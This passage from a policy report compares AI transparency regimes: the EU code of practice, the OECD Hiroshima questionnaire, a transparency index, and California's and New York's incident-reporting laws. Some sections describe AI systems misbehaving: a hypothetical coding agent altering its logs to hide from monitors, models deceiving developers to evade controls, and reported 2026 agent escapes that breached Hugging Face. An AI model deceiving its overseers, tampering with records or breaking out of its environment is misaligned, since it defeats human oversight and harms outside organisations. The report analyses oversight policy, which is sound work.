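Comparing drafts can show that a company asked for a change and that the text then changed in that direction, as happened with the discrimination clause. But the chairs could have made that change anyway. They understood systemic risk in the Act to mean risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate. They may have moved the clause because they saw this themselves, or because the companies had correctly pointed it out.

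Politics may also have played a part. In February 2025, shortly after Meta and Google criticised the code, Virkkunen promised that it would create no "extra burden". The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. News of it emerged in late April, after the third draft, so the letter is a more plausible influence on the final text than on the changes the two campaign groups had identified by then.

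Lobbying may still have weakened the requirement for outside evaluation, even though the requirement survived. Without lobbying, the chairs might have kept the broader assessment or made the AI Office a tester. A non-profit representative told the campaign groups that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules. So lobbying may have affected the code as a whole more than it affected this measure.

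The minutes of the provider workshops and the written submissions would help settle the matter, especially alongside the chairs' reasons for each change. The Commission had said that the AI Office was "ensuring transparency" into the workshops. But in December 2025, five months after the code came out, the researcher Mateus Carvalho had to file a formal request for the list of participants and records of the meetings. The exchange is public on AsktheEU, a website for such requests. After two months, the Commission asked him to limit his request to 15 documents, although it held hundreds of feedback forms on the drafts and about five sets of workshop minutes. It later sent him files in three batches. The AI Office could have published the minutes after each round, with trade secrets removed, while participants still had time to reply.

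### Small firms

Small firms could comment like anyone else, but a company that only built products on other firms' models could not join the provider workshops. The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for such companies only in the last round, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Civil society groups said the organisers had by then told them to expect only minor changes. The chairs' submission totals do not show how many came from small firms.

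The final safety chapter has simpler terms for small and medium-sized firms (fewer than 250 employees under EU law) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750), which must also stay below limits on turnover or assets. These firms may give less detail in their model reports where their size makes this necessary. They can have one board member oversee risk where a larger company would need a committee, and the AI Office may help them arrange outside evaluation.

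These terms sensibly reduce paperwork without removing the tests, but they may also help companies that don't need the help. A start-up with 100 employees, a billion euros from investors and almost no sales could qualify as small, because a firm needs to meet only one of the two financial limits.

The chairs wrote the safety chapter for about five to 15 providers, so few small firms should need it. But they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The duties could then fall on companies well behind the frontier. The chairs urged the Commission to update the threshold or find another way to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

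### Who signed

By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to a passage from the Commission's website that AI for Less Suffering reproduces.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, that it would not sign, according to *AI Act* by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. The refusal is little evidence about the final text, because Meta had already announced the same decision in February. UGGC Avocats adds that the Commission plans stricter checks on companies that do not sign.

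Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some EU officials had made big companies' signatures the measure of the code's success. During the drafting, each company could therefore threaten not to sign. One civil society representative told the campaign groups that without those signatures the code would be "a joke". Yet the Commission had the power to approve the code through a legal act that gave it general validity across the EU, even if the companies didn't sign. A regulator willing to use such a power has less reason to make concessions to win signatures.

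In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to help companies apply the code consistently before the Commission's enforcement powers began that August. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported in late July that OpenAI had published an account of how its safety work followed the code.

The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office explained how data on the use of released models could reveal risks that earlier tests had missed. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies might use to justify advancing a model's capabilities because a competitor has already released something unsafe. The AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances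 and with safeguards. The clauses could undo much of what the code requires, and the taskforce, a forum for the AI Office and the companies that signed the code, is now discussing their limits.

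## The OECD's public questionnaire for AI developers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, publishes AI companies' answers to its questionnaire in full but does not check whether they are true. By contrast, signatories of the EU code send full reports on their models to the AI Office, and the public sees summaries at most.

The questionnaire came out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which G7 governments launched at their 2023 summit in Hiroshima. That December, G7 ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. The G7 later asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies followed the code. Twenty organisations in 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire in the summer of 2024, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI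 Process*, and the OECD opened the final version on 7 February 2025.

The OECD reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped develop the questions. Consulting them was reasonable because companies know what they can answer, but they are unlikely to have suggested questions they would hate to answer in public.

### Thirty-nine questions and three checks

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, public reporting, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. One question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" A long question on security includes "How often are security measures reviewed?" and "Does your organization have an insider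 threat detection program?"

Two of the 39 questions concern the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. None requires a test result, a count of incidents or a supporting document.

A company answers through an online form and attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff then check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD publishes the report, lists the company with its logo, and expects a new report every year.

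The OECD may ask a company for supporting information in private, and it can remove the company from the list if its report proves inaccurate. But OECD staff do not look for inaccuracies, so an outsider would have to find one. Removal is also a milder sanction than the penalties California and New York can impose over their required transparency reports.

Even the check for completeness is loose. One of the shortest reports is the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than 10 employees. When the OECD asked whether it demonstrated transparency through any other methods, the consultancy wrote "yes" followed by a comma and nothing else. On labelling AI-generated content, it wrote "no, not yet. How can we find the standards?" The OECD published both answers. The second is at least candid, and would be useful to officials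 who want to know what small firms need.

### Who answered and who did not

The first round produced 25 reports by the end of 2025. Respondents included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Japanese telecommunications companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 24 reports. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees, three from those with 50 to 249, none from those with 10 to 49, and three from those with fewer than 10.

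The OECD's list shows another 35 reports by the end of November 2026. At least 15 of the first 25 respondents had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no respondents in the first round. One French newcomer is RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Many of the others also use AI or build products on it, so the growth in numbers has probably added little safety evidence about frontier models.

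The list does not include Meta, xAI or the French developer Mistral, although Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May to complete the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek cannot take part because China is outside the groups of countries whose companies are eligible.

### What the OECD concluded from the answers

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analysed the first 20 reports. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (OECD, 2025). Larger developers tended to have more advanced systems for assessing risks to society. Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in client contracts, according to MLex (2025).

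The OECD had not verified the answers, so these findings cover only what companies wrote. A large company may have better safety practices or just more people to describe its practices.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical, finding most answers general and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described their testing programmes but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some of the best-resourced developers, which face the most public scrutiny, gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to their own publications.

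Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining what it does. Companies could also choose whether to describe one model or the whole organisation. Thirteen described the organisation, one focused on particular models and ten did both, so readers often cannot compare two reports, even detailed ones.

### One question, four answers

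In one question, the OECD asked companies to describe how they test whether a model or system is ready to leave development. The table compares the 2025 answer from Data Privacy and AI with those from OpenAI, Anthropic and KYP.ai, whose reports have the same title. KYP.ai is a German company that sells software that analyses how its customers' employees work.

| Company | Employees | Answer | What a reader could check |
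|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 250 or more | Over 100 outside testers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its release; government institutes and two independent groups have also tested models | The outside groups' own accounts, and a document by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 250 or more | See a section of Anthropic's website | Whatever that section contains at the time |
| KYP.ai | 50 to 249 | It attacks each new version of its software with security tools such as Burp Suite before customers receive it | Test reports, if KYP.ai agrees to share them |
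| Data Privacy and AI | Fewer than 10 | It is a consultancy and refers to other companies' testing tools | Almost nothing |

OpenAI's answer is the most specific, but its figures describe the testers rather than their findings. It omits how many attacks succeeded and whether OpenAI changed or delayed the release as a result. GPT-4o had also been on the market for 11 months by the time of this answer. The names of the outside testers, METR and Apollo, are probably the most valuable part because these organizations could publicly contradict OpenAI.

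KYP.ai described ordinary software security testing, which would not reveal whether a model gives dangerous advice. That may be adequate for a company that sells office software. It also named outside audits from 2023 to 2025, which a customer could follow up. But it offered its technical documents only on request, so the public cannot check much of what it wrote.

Anthropic referred readers to the Transparency Hub on its website in 36 of its 39 answers. Bogen and colleagues list its report at 10 pages, one more than the consultancy's, while Microsoft's ran to 60. Linking saves a company from repeating itself, and the linked pages may well contain more detail than a typical answer. But Anthropic can change those pages at any time, and the OECD has no dated record of what they said when the company submitted its answers.

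### Scoring companies from outside

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, outsiders decide whether a company has disclosed enough. California's experts relied on its 2024 edition. For the first edition, in 2023, a team that included Rishi Bommasani defined 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a developer could make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) recounts that the team collected what 10 companies had published, scored it and let the companies dispute their scores before releasing the results.

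| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from new disclosures. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company assessed in both years published something new. Giving companies a fixed list of missing items and a public score seems to have brought out information that an open question might not have. In 2023, no single company met more than 54 of the 100 indicators, but at least one company met each of 82 indicators, so it is hard for a developer to call any of those 82 disclosures impossible when a competitor has made it.

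Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes individual companies as having become much less transparent. But some of the fall in scores that year may reflect a harder test rather than greater secrecy. The team had made several indicators stricter and added new ones, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, which makes the averages for the two years less comparable.

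Companies' transparency scores varied widely in 2025, with the best group scoring around 75, a middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15 (Stanford University, 2025). IBM came first with 95. AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* reports that IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to give outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data and to let them examine it. In the 2024 edition, companies were especially reluctant to disclose their models' effects on society.

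Officials cannot treat a missing OECD report as a warning that a company is secretive, because the OECD's list omits IBM, the most open company in the index, as well as Meta. As in Dye's model, officials can infer little from a company's silence when some silent companies have nothing to hide.

Unlike a voluntary questionnaire, the index can include companies that would rather not take part. But it still depends on what companies publish, and it awards points for disclosing information whether that information is reassuring or alarming. Companies may also dislike being ranked. Bogen and colleagues write that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the OECD's respondents and found objections to the researchers' proposal for scoring the reports.

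### Cheap answers and useful ones

The OECD estimated in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that the first version would take three to four hours to complete if the company had the information to hand. That is a small burden compared with four years of complying with an EPA rule. But open-ended questions can be more work for a small firm than they seem, because it must first figure out what kind of answer the OECD wants. Firms that build on other companies' models also struggled with questions about data and risk that only their suppliers could answer. The UK had encountered the same problem with its self-assessment tool.

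The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, launched in May 2026, deals with some of this. Companies state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI, and the OECD marks each question with the roles it applies to. Many questions now begin with checkboxes. The OECD also asks who can decide to release a model and what evidence they need, which is more pointed than most of the original questions.

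Tick-boxes make companies easier to compare and save small firms time, but they can leave out a lot of detail. A company may tick "Independent third-party red teaming" whether outsiders tested its model for two days or six months. Still, a tick is specific enough to be proved false, for example if a former employee could show that no outsider had ever tested the model. OpenAI's 2025 statement that it used "a multi-faceted approach" to identify risks is too vague to disprove.

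The OECD would get better evidence by asking more demanding questions. It could ask for the dates of a company's last three security reviews and who carried them out, instead of how often the company reviews its security. It could ask for every test of the newest model for dangerous abilities, with the result and any change the company made in response, instead of how testing informs decisions. A complete list would leave less room for selective disclosure. Bogen and colleagues recommended adding quantitative measures and identifying which parts of a report an outsider had audited, when, and with what findings.

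A public questionnaire can collect only limited detail, because some precise answers would help thieves or competitors. The OECD tells companies to leave out confidential information. A regulator could publish the basic answers and collect the sensitive ones privately, but someone would then have to read and check them.

Detailed questions also take longer to answer, and the OECD's respondents now range from OpenAI to consultancies with a handful of staff. A regulator could ask every company to complete the short form and ask only frontier developers for test results and dates, since they have the results and the resources to compile them.

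## Reporting duties in California and New York

A company that ignores the OECD's questionnaire risks embarrassment at most, but a large AI developer that fails to report a serious incident to California risks a penalty of up to $1 million. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which built on the state's 2025 expert review, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later.

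Neither law makes developers wait for officials to approve a model. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting such laws into practice, that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later rules. The guide discloses that some of its contributors have since changed jobs, including Michael Chen, who is now at the state office that receives developers' reports.

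### Who must report what

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table combines the text of New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, with two law firms' summaries, Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* and MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

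| Duty | Who has it | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | By release | By release |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large ones only | Yes | Yes |
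| Publish summaries of risk assessments for a new model | Large ones only | By release | By release |
| Send confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Large ones only | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Register and pay fees | Large ones only | No | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing certain whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Yes | No such rule |

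Both laws require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for breaking the reporting rules.

The computation threshold also excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models, if the states count operations as the company does. Those models would not be frontier models under either law, so Anthropic would not have to report an incident involving one of them, although California encourages developers to report such incidents.

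### What developers publish

The safety framework is a large developer's account of how it manages catastrophic risk. It covers ten subjects, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with the reason for it, within 30 days.

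The OECD's respondents often didn't distinguish clearly between what they did and what they planned to do. Under the California and New York laws, a framework is a commitment, and New York can fine a large developer that violates its own framework. This makes frameworks more valuable as evidence, but it also gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

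Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. None of this is safety evidence. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework.

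Developers can leave unfavorable results out of a summary. Signatories of the EU code must send officials all relevant test results, with random samples of what the model did, but California and New York don't require that much detail. New York forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that failed four tests and described only the one it passed might well break that rule, but the attorney general would have to learn about the failed tests to enforce it.

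An employee could tell the state about catastrophic risks. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose these risks, and the employees can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. Anyone else may still report an incident as a member of the public, but without this law's protection.

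### One incident report, field by field

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

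Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

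This list is narrow. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not meet the definition. The 2025 review had recommended starting with a few tightly defined harms, but waiting for an injury defeats much of the purpose of reporting a theft.

California's rules, which Counsel Stack reproduces, require four fields in an incident report. New York requires the same four. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its internal coding agents hid its actions from the company's monitors on 10 February.

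| Required field | What the company might write | What officials would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 10 February 2027 | When the company found out, and so whether it reported on time |
| Why it qualifies | The model deceived us to avoid monitoring, which materially raised catastrophic risk | How the company judged the increase in risk |
| Short, plain description | A coding agent altered its activity logs for six hours | What caused it, and how often other agents have done the same |
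| Link to internal use | Yes | Which model it was, and whether customers can use it |

These fields are a minimum, so the states can ask for more on their forms. They should add the date of discovery, the name of the model, and what the company has changed since. The company may amend its report if it learns more, but it does not have to.

The second field also shows that the company decides whether an event qualifies. This is a deeper problem because officials receive no report of the cases it rejects. They could check the company's judgment if it also kept a short log of near misses, with its reason for not reporting each one, and let officials inspect the log.

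In this example, the California report is due by 16 March and the New York report by 4 March. New York counts from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, while California counts from when the company discovers the incident. California's wording may make it easier for a company to argue that its investigation has not yet discovered one. A very early report will contain mistakes, but officials can correct them later, whereas a danger may spread during a two-week wait.

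When people face imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. In New York, it must also report to the state's AI office within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The first year in California

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports through a secure portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. By early December 2026, the office had apparently not published how many reports it had received, so the public could not tell whether developers had reported many incidents or none.

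The law's main test came that summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was reported hurt, and a breach of this kind causes far less than a billion dollars in damage, so it was doubtful at best that SB 53 required a report. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed California's 2024 bill, called for an amendment to SB 53 that would have developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

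In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to consult experts on changes to the law. One change would add losses of control like the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The proposal suggests his office also doubted whether the existing definition covered such incidents. The agencies' recommendations were due by 16 November.

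That same day, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he accused it of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below the $1 million maximum under SB 53. He may have used older laws because SB 53 did not fit the facts, or only because they offered remedies he wanted, such as a court order to end the nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

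The attorney general's office wrote in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first 11 months.

Critics had predicted that enforcement would be difficult. ARI, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quoted Newsom as calling the law "a little, not enough". In September 2026 he signed two bills that should help, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors. California does not have to publish the application criteria for the assessors until May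 2027 or finish key work on the register until December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Neither bill by itself requires developers to submit their SB 53 filings to an outside check, a requirement the experts were also to consider.

### What a report on internal use should contain

The summer's breaches happened during testing, and some involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Outsiders cannot examine such a model without the company's help, so the confidential summaries of risk from internal use may be the most valuable information California receives.

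Large developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models, but the laws largely do not specify what the summary must contain. The wording could also give a company a reason to assess little, since it would then have less to summarise. Large developers must also describe in their safety frameworks how they assess internal use, which limits this problem, but a vague framework would require only a vague assessment.

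In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) tried to fill the gap. They looked at models that do privileged work inside a company, such as writing research code, generating training data or testing other models. These include models that customers can also use. They sorted possible disclosures into four categories and considered how each could cause problems for the developer.

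| Category | Example question | Possible harm from answering |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Competitors may learn about a model before its release |
| Usage | How long do the models work without human steering: seconds, hours or days? | Competitors may copy the company's methods |
| Safety measures | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, may learn how to avoid them |
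| Governance | Which uses of internal models are forbidden? | The company may avoid looking closely at its own practices |

Most of these harms come from publication, so Charnock and colleagues would give the public a general summary and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors. They recognise that no confidentiality rule can remove the worry that a regulator may dislike what it reads.

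For companies that will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues picked four priorities: what bad behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safety measures are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last question is the best for a regulator because the answer is a number an inspector could check against the company's records. The question about safety measures would be stronger if it also asked whether they had worked. Charnock and colleagues include stress tests in their full list but not in the priorities, which they chose partly to limit the burden on companies.

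They would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce but can be slow. New York's current guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to submit a summary, so a model first used internally on 1 July might not appear in one until 30 October. An early report on each major new model would be well worth the extra work, since Anthropic alone finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

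Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check the report. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because officials could later use their published frameworks against them. That seems too optimistic, since a written record deters a company only if someone is likely to learn the truth. METR, for example, could criticise the public version of Anthropic's August risk report only because it had read the private one.

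### What the public will see

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports from its public records law. New York exempts the first two. Companies can therefore be frank without revealing their plans to rivals or their weaknesses to hackers, but the public cannot see whether officials respond well to what they receive.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports start a year later and may also include recommended changes to the law. With only a handful of developers, even an anonymised table of three incidents could reveal who was involved, so officials may remove the details that would make it useful.

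An annual total will also be hard to interpret, because zero incidents could mean that nothing happened, that the definition excluded what did happen, or that companies didn't report it. The states could make the total more informative by publishing how many developers filed internal-use summaries on time, how many incidents officials investigated, and how many reports came from the public. California's officials must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

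Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York requires them to describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. They do not have to send the full text to the state automatically. Officials could learn a lot by requesting unredacted copies of a few randomly chosen documents each year, if they have the power to demand them.

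California might stop receiving incident reports. If the federal government adopts an equivalent or stricter reporting standard, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with that standard instead, even if it doesn't require reports to California. New York has a similar option but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time.

### The example of aviation

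The US aviation scheme that Bommasani and colleagues cited is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that can punish pilots. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The immunity does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents. NASA removes names from the reports and shares the lessons.

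| | US aviation system | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, voluntarily | Companies, because the law requires it |
| What they report | Mostly mistakes and near misses | Mostly serious harm |
| Who receives the report | An agency with no power to punish them | A state office that may share it with other agencies |
| What reporting gains them | Protection from some penalties | No immunity for what they report |

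New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general where appropriate. A developer that reports promptly may therefore help build a case against itself, and it may face no consequences if it instead decides that an event does not qualify. The fine for failing to report counters the temptation not to report only if someone else is likely to expose the event.

The states could copy part of the aviation system while still requiring developers to report serious harm, with no immunity for causing it. For near misses, an agency with no enforcement role could accept voluntary reports from companies and their employees. The state could agree not to fine a company for an honest mistake that it reported quickly and then fixed. The Hugging Face attack would have been too serious for this channel, but reports of earlier, smaller escapes might have reached officials in time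 to prompt a warning. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because a report about an unusual model could come from only a few companies.

### New York's new office

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with that of California's SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to MoFo. Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that industry lobbying had already weakened SB 53. New York therefore adopted some of the results of that lobbying when it copied California's text.

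New York still went further than California in several respects, mainly by putting a financial regulator in charge. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the law within the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks' cybersecurity.

Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the previous five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

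The statement contains no safety evidence, but DIGIT can use it to identify which companies to ask for evidence. DIGIT will also publish a list of the companies that have filed, according to New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Because filing is compulsory, a company's absence from this list will mean more than its absence from the OECD's. However, the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of the smallest company that must file.

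Large developers also pay for DIGIT's work in proportional shares. DIGIT can collect the money even from a developer that dislikes its conclusions, unlike an assessor that relies on companies' goodwill. The legislature did not specify how to calculate the shares. Equal shares would cost a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue as much as a far larger one, so shares based on revenue would be fairer.

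The department can write binding rules, a broad power that the California agency lacks, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The New York State Senate's *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (2026) mentions rules that could require developers to provide more information after an incident and to send their safety frameworks directly to the office. New York could use this power to expand its sparse incident form and specify what internal-use summaries must contain, without a new law.

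It had apparently not proposed any such rules by early December 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September, with more to follow. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has since opened its registration portal and published guidance on the quarterly deadlines, and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

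New York has also started building some capacity to check what companies write. A new centre at Binghamton University will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has gone further with a similar law that will require independent audits and also takes effect in January 2027.

These reporting duties could be temporary. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

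### Does revenue follow risk?

Both states reserve the heavier duties for large developers so that younger companies can work on products instead of quarterly reports. A business that only builds on someone else's model has no duties under these laws. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that SB 53 took account of start-ups' needs. The firm still argued that the law could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies, and the lobbying group Chamber of Progress warned that it could discourage start-ups, as Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*.

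These complaints are hard to reconcile with how few start-ups the laws cover. New York's original text combined the 10^26 threshold with a threshold of more than $100 million in computing costs for a single model, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A company that can spend anything close to that can also complete a four-field report after a serious incident.

The opposite objection is stronger. Revenue measures what a company sells, which may have little to do with how dangerous its models are. A research laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and sell nothing. It would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, even though it might use its model only internally. The previous-year rule also adds a delay, so a developer whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would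 not count as large until January 2028.

New York's original law measured a developer's size by its spending on computation. It also covered models trained on a frontier model's output to reach similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no separate test for such models, so a developer could train a very capable one and stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

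Some New York lawmakers want to return to a spending test. Their proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. It would also require annual outside audits, quarterly reports on research done by AI and a senior officer's signature on filings. Fines for violations would grow by the day. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company can build, although a spending test would still miss the cheap copies.

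The states could limit the most burdensome duties to large developers and still enforce the easy ones against all frontier developers. An incident report takes little time and may prevent serious harm, so a frontier developer of any size that hides an incident should face a penalty scaled to what it can pay.

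## The EU AI Office's binding requests for information

In California and New York, developers decide whether an event is serious enough to report, whereas the EU's AI Office can choose what to ask them. The Office is part of the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to fine companies that ignore the Office's questions or answer them falsely.

### From dialogue to fines

The Office still prefers to begin with a technical compliance dialogue, an informal discussion between its staff and a provider about how the company assesses and reduces the risks of its models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

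The informal approach had mixed results in the year before the Office could compel providers to respond. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones hesitated to share information, even the summary of training data that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

| Tool | What the Office can do with it | Known use by early December 2026 |
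|---|---|---|
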